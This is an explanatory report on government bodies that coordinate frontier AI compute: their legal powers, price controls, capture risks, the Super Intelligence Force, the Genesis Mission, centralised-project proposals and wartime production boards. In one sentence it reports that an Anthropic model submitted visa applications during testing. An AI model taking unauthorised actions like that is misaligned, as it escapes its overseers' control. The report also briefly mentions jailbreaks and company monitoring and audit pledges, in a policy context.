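# State bodies that coordinate frontier AI capacity: legal authority, price-setting and the risk of capture

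## What would a state body for AI capacity coordinate, and with what powers?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies train these models with a program that processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs), and customers usually rent them by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one GPU.

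Chips differ in speed, so the research organisation Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Spending has also grown. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

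Several governments have set up, or are considering, a coordinating body, meaning a public body meant to steer AI compute, research or industrial capacity across several companies or agencies. Its power depends first on which inputs it can influence, and different companies in different countries control those inputs.

### The inputs and who controls them

The chain begins with chip design. Nvidia, an American company, supplied about 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main chip sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart on the data site Voronoi. Google, which designs its own chips, came second with a little over a fifth.

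Nvidia designs its chips but has most of them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. A market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said that every leading AI chip still passes through TSMC's factories. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), summarising a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, places TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory maker SK hynix at chokepoints in the supply chain. None of the three is American, so even a US body with sweeping domestic powers would have to negotiate over much of what it wanted to coordinate.

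Chip fabrication capacity was already tight at the start of 2026. TSMC's chief executive told investors that its most advanced lines could meet only about a third of customers' demand, according to Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. More spending cannot fix this quickly. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), expected the shortfall to last at least two more years because TSMC must first build and equip new cleanrooms.

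A further step, packaging, joins the processor and its memory into one unit. By October 2026, packaging tools took up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which also relayed an unconfirmed report that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for packaging. But TSMC's finance chief said that month that the company would ensure enough packaging capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Memory is also in short supply. SK hynix describes its output as effectively sold out through 2029 in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

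The finished chips go into data centres, and frontier AI developers do not always own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An official who wanted to change how much compute OpenAI has would therefore have to deal with the companies it rents from. Google is an awkward case because it both rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it. Epoch AI also estimates that the top frontier companies do not use a good deal of the world's AI compute, some of which ranks advertisements and recommends videos. A body that wanted to help frontier developers could find chips there, but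 their current users would lose them.

Rents are the easiest sign of scarcity to read, but they do not all move in the same direction. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports, using figures from the data firm Silicon Data, that the spot rent of Nvidia's B200 chip, the price for immediate use, was 28% higher in November 2026 than in May. Yet contract rents for two newer Nvidia chips, the B300 and GB300, fell by 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that figure alongside a comment from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out and hires chips, that rents were rising for large blocks of well-connected chips and falling for blocks below about 5,000. Musk was looking for chips to rent at the time and gave no rent figures, but the distinction is plausible because training a large model needs thousands of chips exchanging data at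 high speed. If it holds, a GPU-hour in a big cluster and a GPU-hour in a small one are different goods, and an official who set one price for both would misprice at least one.

Electricity is scarce in a different way, because new supply takes years to add. The final part of *Compute in America*, a 2025 series by the US think tank IFP, put the capital cost of an H100 data centre at about $11,250 per chip per year, and the cost of power at only 5% of that. Operators could easily afford to pay more for power, but paying more would not get it to them quickly. A new American transmission line takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Utilities, grid operators and permitting offices control access to new power, so governments already have some influence over it.

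Researchers are the last resource to coordinate. Companies keep them with pay, interesting work and access to chips, but they can resign. A state body has little direct control over them but strong indirect control through chips. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a smaller share to final training runs. Whoever decides which teams get chips for experiments therefore has a large say in which research happens.

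### A scale of powers

Governments can steer these inputs with several instruments. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and describes each from the viewpoint of a company that operates a data centre.

| Power | What the operator would experience |
|---|---|
| Collecting information | The operator must report how many chips it runs, how much electricity they draw and who rents them. |
| Convening companies | Officials invite the operator, its rivals and the local utility to work out a sequence for connecting new sites to the grid. |
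| Funding and buying | The body pays part of the construction cost, or signs a five-year contract for a tenth of the GPU-hours. |
| Ordering priority | The body places a priority order for a defence project, and the operator must fill it before the orders of customers who booked earlier. |
| Allocating | The body decides how many GPU-hours each customer receives, whatever the others would have paid. |
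| Fixing prices | The body forbids the operator to charge more than $3 per GPU-hour (a price ceiling), or guarantees it at least $2 (a price floor). |
| Owning | The state buys the data centre, and its appointees choose the customers and set the terms. |

An operator can decline a state body's invitation to meet or its offer of funding. The first power that compels the business itself is the priority order, whose main legal basis in the United States is the Defense Production Act of 1950. After filling a priority order, the operator can still sell its remaining computing hours to whomever it likes, whereas full allocation leaves it no hours to sell freely.

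The ranking is only rough. A price ceiling of $3 has no effect while the going rent is $2.50, but a government that buys half of an operator's output can dictate a great deal through an ordinary contract. State ownership may mean only one public supercomputer in a market full of private ones, and it need not put officials in charge of every decision. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes arrangements in which the people who depend on a shared resource make its rules together, and treats publicly funded computing pools in the United States and Europe as possible places to use them.

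A state body's stronger powers would depend on its power to collect information, which seems the mildest. Using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, Epoch AI could only estimate Google DeepMind's compute at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A body with no better information could not ration chips sensibly, because it could not tell whether a company was short of chips or hoarding them.

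### Four roles in one office

A state body can use the same powers for different purposes, depending on its role. As a promoter, it wants the industry to grow and judges itself by the number of data centres opened and models released. As a regulator, it sets limits and must sometimes stop a project. It may also be a customer that rents compute or models for ministries and the armed forces and wants them to be cheap and reliable. And it may be an owner that wants its shares or machines to gain value.

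Governments often give several of these jobs to one office, and there are decent reasons to do so. IFP's proposal deliberately combines promotion and regulation. IFP argues that because AI companies are racing one another, a company that spends heavily on protecting its models from foreign spies falls behind. If the state offers faster permits and help with financing power plants in return for strong security, security becomes commercially sensible. An office with nothing to offer would have to rely on penalties.

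An office that both promotes and regulates AI capacity faces a conflict when an operator it has helped breaks the security rules. The obvious response is to withdraw the operator's permits, but that delays the construction the office is trying to promote. If the office is also a customer, it may hesitate to suspend a supplier that the defence ministry uses every day. If it also owns the state's data centre, it may be tempted to set strict rules for private operators because they raise the value of its own facility. These conflicts can arise without corruption, because officials in a combined office have to deal with the consequences of enforcement in their other roles.

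### What a price does, and what has to replace it

Only one customer can use a given GPU-hour, whereas a finished model can be copied without taking anything away from the original. If customers want more GPU-hours than exist, some have to go without, and in a market the price usually determines who.

Suppose an operator has 300 GPU-hours to rent tonight and five customers want 100 each. The most they would pay per hour is $8, $6, $5, $3 and $2.50. At $2, all five want their hours and the operator is 200 short. At $4, the last two drop out and the other three take exactly the 300 hours available. The operator doesn't need to know what any customer plans to do with the machines. A high price also gives operators a reason to build more, though in late 2026 waits for cleanrooms, tools and turbines limit that effect. In the short run, a higher price mostly determines who gets the existing chips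 and how much their owners earn.

Willingness to pay is an imperfect guide to what a use is worth to the public. The customer who will pay no more than $2.50 might be a university group studying a rare disease on a small grant. This is a serious reason to override the price.

If the same 300 hours have a price ceiling of $2, all five customers apply, for 500 hours in total, and someone must allocate the hours by a rule other than price. First come, first served favors whoever heard early. A lottery is fair but ignores how the hours would be used. Equal shares give each customer 60 hours, which may be useless for a job that needs 100. Ranking applicants by the merit of their projects sounds best but is the hardest to do, because the official has to compare very different projects by relying on applicants who all have reason to exaggerate.

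The official also has to prevent resale. A customer who receives 100 hours at $2 could resell them at $4 and make $200. Across a million GPUs rented around the clock for a year, the same $2 gap comes to about $17.5 billion. Companies will spend substantial sums to get the lower price. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means putting effort into winning favours from government instead of producing something of value.

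Private sellers already ration chips, so it would be wrong to compare the official with a perfect auction. TSMC plans production around customers' yearly forecasts, and Maruccia reports that in early 2026 TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips. According to Tom's Hardware, customers who want more than their original share in 2027 may have to pay a premium, so allocation depends on both price and TSMC's judgement. At least in fabrication, a state body would be replacing the manufacturer's discretion with its own.

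### Regulatory capture and politicised control

Companies stand to gain a great deal from this kind of discretion, and politicians can gain as much. Pressure from either group can distort how it is used.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body regularly serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In a body that allocates compute, staff on loan from the largest operators might draft criteria that favor companies already running large clusters, leaving newcomers to wait. A single decision that pleases the industry is weak evidence of capture, because a faster grid connection, for example, may benefit both the operator and everyone else.

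Politicised control is the use of a body's powers to make companies serve officials' private, partisan or unauthorised ends. For example, an official might tell an operator that its next permit depends on dropping a customer who has criticised the minister. A lawful priority order for the army is a proper use of the power even if the operator dislikes filling it, so a company's dislike of an order does not show that the order is politicised.

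Capture and politicised control are opposites, since companies influence officials in the first and officials influence companies in the second. Protection against one can weaken protection against the other. If a minister can overrule the body's staff, companies gain less by befriending the staff, but the minister gains power over the companies. If the body is independent of ministers, its staff may hear from hardly anyone except the companies.

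The two failures can still occur together, most simply when an operator gets priority access to scarce chips and a licensing rule that keeps rivals out, in exchange for giving the official a campaign donation or a new data centre in a marginal district. They can also occur together without a bargain, when the largest companies write the rules and officials pressure smaller companies that have no allies in government. To an outsider, a generous allocation to a leading AI company looks the same in all these cases as it does when it is honest policy. Telling them apart requires evidence of who asked for the decision and what, if anything, they gave in return.

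## Which coordinating bodies exist or have been proposed, and what is the case for them?

By December 2026 the United States had two bodies that coordinate parts of frontier AI: the Super Intelligence Force, which senior officials run from the White House, and the Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy. Neither can force a private company to do anything it has not agreed to. China is building a national network to share out computing power. Several writers have proposed bodies with far more power, up to a single government project that would do all frontier training.

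### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not imply that machines have surpassed people. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that the post gave no indication of what authority the group would have.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The vice president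 and the defence and treasury secretaries are members. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its report to the president on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, in mid-February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a modest charter under which industry remains the main manager of risk and the Force recommends ways to strengthen the federal response using agencies' existing powers. But the president can extend the advisory group's work or hand its functions to a permanent agency.

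The leaders split the work. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the companies' safety pledges, and Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Kupor is consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries. The Force has also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, places Sacks and Michael among the officials wary of new regulation, and Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who have encouraged some oversight.

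*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting such incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

### The Accord and its deadlines

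Clayton's working group looks after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board to receive the findings. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

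The Accord originally had no dates, but officials and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without having a completed audit by the time the Force reports.

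On the scale of powers, the Force has the power to convene and part of the power to collect information. Its reporting system would cover incidents, and officials would learn little from these reports about how many chips a company runs or who rents them. The charter also leaves open whether the law should require companies to report incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has no announced power to fund data centres, place priority orders, allocate compute, fix prices or own anything.

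The Force's members come from agencies with more power than the Force itself. The Pentagon can place priority orders, and the FTC can investigate companies and take them to court, so an invitation from the Force is harder to decline than its charter suggests. Ferguson's position is also awkward, because he is a vice chair of the body that oversees the companies' meetings under the Accord and one of the officials who would police any unlawful agreement between them. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

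Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. The next president could quickly abolish the Force if it has no statute behind it.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is older and has more resources to allocate. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, leads it. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. Its director, Darío Gil, says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion that Americans spend on research and development each year within a decade.

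The order directs the energy secretary to build a shared platform that combines computing, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The secretary must identify at least 20 national scientific challenges within 60 days, inventory available federal computing within 90, and try to demonstrate a working platform on one challenge within 270. Agencies that take part must use the platform for research on those challenges, within the limits of their missions and budgets. Companies join by agreement.

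Genesis mostly works through grants. It received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, a success rate of less than 6%, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Teams usually keep ownership of what they invent, and the government gets rights to use it. The largest awards so far include $159 million for 12 projects in October 2026. In one of those projects, the physics laboratory Fermilab will try to cut the time needed to design specialised chips from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

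These research projects use AI, but few have much to do with building the next frontier model. Frontier companies are linked to them through compute. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors, and the total had reached $2.5 billion by late November. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can do.

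The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the companies' figure includes access to models and may cover several years. Still, a coordinating body that gets this much of its compute from the industry is not in a strong position to ration the industry's compute. Funding is also contentious inside the department. Gil disputes reports that his office has diverted other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

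Genesis can convene parties and provide funding, and officials can allocate time on the state-owned laboratory supercomputers and on compute that companies donate. But the order gives them no authority to move a private customer down the queue, direct how a commercial data centre uses its GPU-hours, or set prices.

### Proposals for stronger bodies

Some proposals involve a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of cognitive work. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether such a project is wise and asks how to make it less dangerous if it happens.

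The proposed project would have internal checks. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to refuse to let a new model be trained. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff who disagreed on safety could raise a formal dissent anonymously through a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a careless or insecure project might harm national security more than leaving development where it is.

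Such a project could end private frontier training without nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse explains in a footnote that this would rely on the Defense Production Act's powers to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities.

Suppose a country has ten clusters big enough to train a frontier model. The government places priority orders for the entire output of nine of them for two years, and the tenth is used to answer users' requests. The AI companies keep their shareholders, staff and existing models, but they can't find the tens of thousands of well-connected chips they need for the next training run, and the small blocks left on the market are no substitute. After two years their models are out of date, and the government is the only possible employer for a researcher who wants to train the best ones.

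OpenAI and Anthropic would be the easiest to displace because they rent their computing capacity, and the government could direct the companies that supply it. Google owns its chips, so officials would have to direct Google's own facilities, which would be a more drastic use of the Act.

The plan would also be expensive, because the government must still pay for what it obtains under a priority order. As much compute as OpenAI used in December 2025 would cost some $20 billion a year, based on IFP's figures for an H100 data centre of about $11,800 per chip per year for capital and power. That is about 40 times what the Senate draft offers Genesis, though newer chips would lower the cost and operators' profits would raise it. Lack of funding may therefore stop such a project before the courts do. Hastings-Woodhouse finds that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow the plan, but that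 its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a central project run as a US-led public-private partnership among allied countries. Governments and companies would carry out frontier training together at a few heavily guarded sites. The partners would agree on a pilot, run it, gradually raise investment based on the results, and then absorb the remaining projects. In the last phase, they would make agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one controlled by a technology giant or a single state.

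Two other parts of Belfield's plan give the partnership its leverage. An international agency would check each country's AI rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. This could work because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each sensitive item on the international nuclear export list has 6 to 59. An allied partnership also suits this supply chain better than a purely American one, because the chokepoints are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

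Belfield acknowledges that control of large clusters would no longer mean control of frontier AI if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less compute or across many small sites. Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario has the same weakness.

Charles Jennings, a former AI company executive, has proposed a third model, a commission like the Atomic Energy Commission. That civilian agency took over the American nuclear programme after the Second World War and owned the country's fissile material. The model is attractive because it would put a dangerous technology under civilian control. One weakness of the analogy is that millions of businesses now depend on the chips and models an AI commission would control, while uranium had few private buyers in 1946.

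### The case for coordination, and the replies

Supporters of coordination start from different problems, and the problems do not all call for the same powers.

Electricity offers the most practical case for coordination, because new supply is slow to arrive no matter how much operators offer to pay. Ten operators may request connections in the same region without knowing one another's plans, and the utility has to guess which sites will go ahead. An office that saw all the plans could put them in a sensible order.

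But public procedures cause part of the delay, and a government can speed up its own permits without gaining any say over chips. Putting operators in order changes who gets gas turbines first but does not produce more of them. Companies can also solve some of this themselves. Seven of them pledged in March 2026 to cover the power and infrastructure costs of their data centres, and Kupor has suggested that they could supply their own power, as MeriTalk reports. The pledge is voluntary, so it may not hold when it becomes expensive. Even so, the electricity problem supports convening the parties and issuing permits faster, but gives officials no reason to decide who trains which model.

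The risk of theft is a better argument for a central project. A thief who copies a model's weights, the internal numbers set in training, gets the model without paying to train it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND, a research organisation, which found that companies may be unable to keep out well-resourced states without government help. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 reached even the third of RAND's five security levels, the one that would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

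Having fewer targets would reduce the risk of theft, up to a point. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 41%. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% chance. Critics reply that spies would turn all their effort on that project, and that a successful theft would take the whole country's combined work. Both points are right, but on these numbers the extra effort would have to roughly quadruple the risk to cancel the advantage. The better reply is that helping companies defend themselves doesn't require taking over their work. IFP's exchange of faster permits for strong security is one way to do this, and it leaves several developers in business.

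Racing between companies is harder to fix with advice and money. Suppose companies A and B are about to release models into a market worth $10 billion. They split it evenly if they release at the same time, but a company that skips testing while its rival tests takes $8 billion of it. Testing costs $1 billion, and every untested release costs each company an average of $2 billion in accidents and lost trust. The table shows what each company earns, in billions of dollars.

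| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 4, B 4 | A −1, B 6 |
| A skips testing | A 6, B −1 | A 1, B 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping, and the same goes for B. So both skip, and each earns $1 billion when it could have earned $4 billion. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern arises whenever being first is worth enough. Neither company can escape it alone, but a rule that binds both would make both better off.

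The Accord is a non-binding version of such a rule. In the example, a promise to test changes nothing unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials think there will be one, because they expect outside audits and reports to company boards to carry serious consequences under securities law. That is plausible for a company that misleads its investors, but less so for one that openly tests very little.

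Opponents of coordination reply that an ordinary safety law could bind every company without a body that steers compute. They also doubt that a government would end the race. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and Kupor argues that slowing down at home would not stop foreign rivals. Officials who think this way would run a central project to win a race between countries, and would have the same incentive to skip testing that A and B have. Belfield's final phase, agreements with adversaries, addresses this directly, but it begins only after the allies have built what their adversaries fear.

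The remaining argument concerns harm to other people. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million and halves a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The precaution prevents $500 million of damage on average, so it is worth taking. But a company worth $40 billion can't lose more than $40 billion, so its own average saving is only $200 million, and its shareholders would do better without the precaution.

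Kupor points to existing product-liability law as part of the answer. That law works for damage a company can pay for, but not for an accident whose damage exceeds what the company can pay. Compulsory insurance or a legal duty to take precautions would work better, and neither requires control of compute. A government project might make the problem worse, because its officials would not pay for an accident themselves and an outside regulator would struggle to stop them. This is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board with powers from Congress.

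Supporters of a monopoly on frontier training need to make the stronger claim that several competing developers are too dangerous however strictly the state regulates them. Whether this is true depends largely on how hard it is to keep very capable AI under human control, and Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus on that question. One careful developer that can stop is safer than five that can't if control is very hard, but rival teams that look for each other's mistakes may be more useful than central command if it is only moderately hard.

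| Body | Powers | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Convenes companies and gathers incident reports; oversees the voluntary Accord | Presidential announcement and charter; no statute of its own | Active; report due in mid-February 2027 |
| Genesis Mission | Convenes, funds research and allocates public and donated compute; the state owns the laboratory supercomputers | Executive order, existing statutes and annual appropriations | Active; 297 projects, with 2027 funding unsettled |
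| Centralised AGI project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Would train models itself and could buy up most large clusters | Possibly the Defense Production Act; an act of Congress for the board | Scenario |
| Allied public-private partnership (Belfield) | Would train models jointly at secure sites, with access to chips as the incentive | Would need agreements between governments | Proposal |
| Commission on the Atomic Energy Commission model (Jennings) | Would put frontier development under a civilian agency | Would need an act of Congress | Proposal |

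## What did wartime and nuclear agencies do with powers of this kind?

Three American agencies together used nearly every power on the scale, from inviting companies to a meeting to owning an industry's key material. The War Industries Board steered industry in the First World War. The War Production Board did so in the Second, while a separate agency controlled prices, and the Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear programme after the war.

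### The War Industries Board, 1917–18

The Wilson administration set up the War Industries Board in July 1917 under an advisory council, and at first the board had no power to give orders. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, its first chairman broke down under the strain and its second resigned because he thought it lacked authority. In the spring of 1918 President Wilson put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge and delegated to him powers that Congress had given the president in two defence acts of 1916. EBSCO says Baruch could then set priorities, requisition supplies, take over factories and buy for the United States and its allies.

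Baruch's main power was setting priorities for materials, because a manufacturer that refused to cooperate could lose supplies for its other products too. Even so, 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, describes him as having to negotiate with the steel and car industries. The threat to cut off materials was least useful against steel makers, because they produced the materials. A history textbook from Macmillan says Baruch relied more on lucrative contracts than on coercion, and recruited staff from the businesses that the War Industries Board regulated.

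A separate committee handled prices, mostly by bargaining with each industry. In September 1917 the steel makers accepted 3.25 cents a pound for steel plate that had been selling for about 11 cents. They agreed knowing that the government could take over their mills.

A single price for a whole industry could either force high-cost producers to close or give low-cost producers large profits. Suppose three mills make steel for $40, $50 and $60 a ton, and the army needs all three. A price of $50 would close the third mill, while a price of $62 would keep it open but give the first a profit of $22 a ton. The steel executive Alva Dinkey raised this problem in July 1917, when he told the secretary of war that only U.S. Steel had costs low enough to charge the Allies the same price as the American government. The committee usually set prices high enough to keep most of the high-cost producers running,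 so the low-cost ones made large profits.

Industrial production rose 20% under the board, according to *War Industries Board*, a page on the wiki Powerbase. That is weak evidence that the board caused the rise, since the government was spending heavily and Baruch had his full powers for only about eight months before the armistice. Wilson closed the board on 1 January 1919, and in 1934 a Senate committee held hearings on wartime profiteering.

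Baruch concluded that the next war would need frozen prices and one powerful executive to allocate resources. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this idea influenced the mobilisation of the 1940s.

### How priority ratings lost their value

In June 1940 Congress let the president put army and navy orders ahead of private ones. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order on 16 January 1942, and Congress widened his powers over industry with further war legislation. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, held all its authority, and the other members could only advise him, as the military historian Gropman explains. But Nelson let the army and navy place their own contracts and attach priority ratings to them.

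Priority ratings determined which orders a supplier was to fill first. The scale initially had three grades, A, B and C, each divided into ten steps. Many officials gave every contract the top rating, A-1, so that they could not be blamed for late deliveries. Contractors could also pass their rating on to any supplier for anything they judged they needed. When A-1 orders began to compete with one another, officials split A-1 into ten steps and later added AA and AAA above it.

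A top rating guarantees delivery only if the factory can fill every order that carries it. A factory that can make 100 valves a month can fill top-rated orders for 40, but if it has top-rated orders for 300, it needs another rule for choosing among them. The rule in force was first come, first served. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of wartime administration, explains that the navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while an urgent army order waited. By then, according to *Defensive War*, another part of the same history, a rating was no more than a "hunting license".

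Even the atomic bomb project had trouble getting equipment. Manhattan District (1947), the project's own procurement history, describes an attempt to buy $5 million of equipment from General Electric in early 1943. About 80% of the company's orders were already rated AA-1, and the project, which had an ordinary AA-3 rating to avoid attention, had to raise its order to AAA. It alone had the authority to give itself that rating. It also borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use in place of copper, because taking that much copper would have disrupted shell production.

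The more basic problem was that the government had ordered more than industry could make. In January 1942 the services' programmes for the year came to about $60 billion, against an estimated feasible maximum of $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10%, but that was still far short of the programmes. The army cut its supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November. *Full Tide of War* says everything else depended on such cuts, which seems right, because no method of allocating steel could fill orders that exceeded the supply.

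### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. The plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium, and the board expected the rest of war production to adjust to the rationing. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July.

To get steel for a destroyer escort, a small warship, the shipyard first drew up a bill of materials, following instructions in the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). The bill listed the weight of each metal in the ship, with an allowance for scrap, and how many months before completion the yard needed it. The navy added up the bills for all its ships and sent the total to the board. A committee there compared the claims of all the agencies with what the mills could produce and gave the navy less than it had asked for, so the navy had to delay or drop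 some ships.

If the yard received 1,000 tons of steel for the quarter, it also received an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket and showed the programme and the month. The yard might keep 800 tons for the hull and pass 200 to the company making the turbines, which might pass 60 of those to a forge. Each of them quoted the number when ordering from a steel mill, which shipped the steel and reported the shipment to the board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

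Allotments did not inflate as priority ratings had, because a shipyard could copy a rating onto as many orders as it liked, but every ton it allotted to a turbine maker came out of its own supply.

The plan was also less centralised than an earlier scheme, in which the board decided how much each factory could buy of each material on a long list. Under the new plan, the board only divided materials among the agencies, of which there were seven at the start and fourteen by the summer of 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The agencies and their contractors then divided them further. Makers of standard goods with many customers instead applied directly to the board.

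Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| | Expected supply | Agencies asked for | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for too much because they expected a cut. For a time, the office that allotted aluminium to aircraft makers seems to have kept two sets of figures, overstating its needs and leaving its production plans unchanged when the board gave it less. More surprisingly, agencies did not pass on all the allotments they received. This suggests the metals were no longer desperately short, because contractors would otherwise have taken every allotment.

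Landon-Lane and Rockoff found little evidence for the long-held view among historians that the plan rescued war production. Munitions output rose by 78% between 1942 and 1943, which the journalist Eliot Janeway attributed to the plan in 1951. But monthly figures show that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. In Landon-Lane and Rockoff's statistical tests, growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944 for most kinds of munitions. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan started. Another test estimated that the plan had a small positive effect on total output, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

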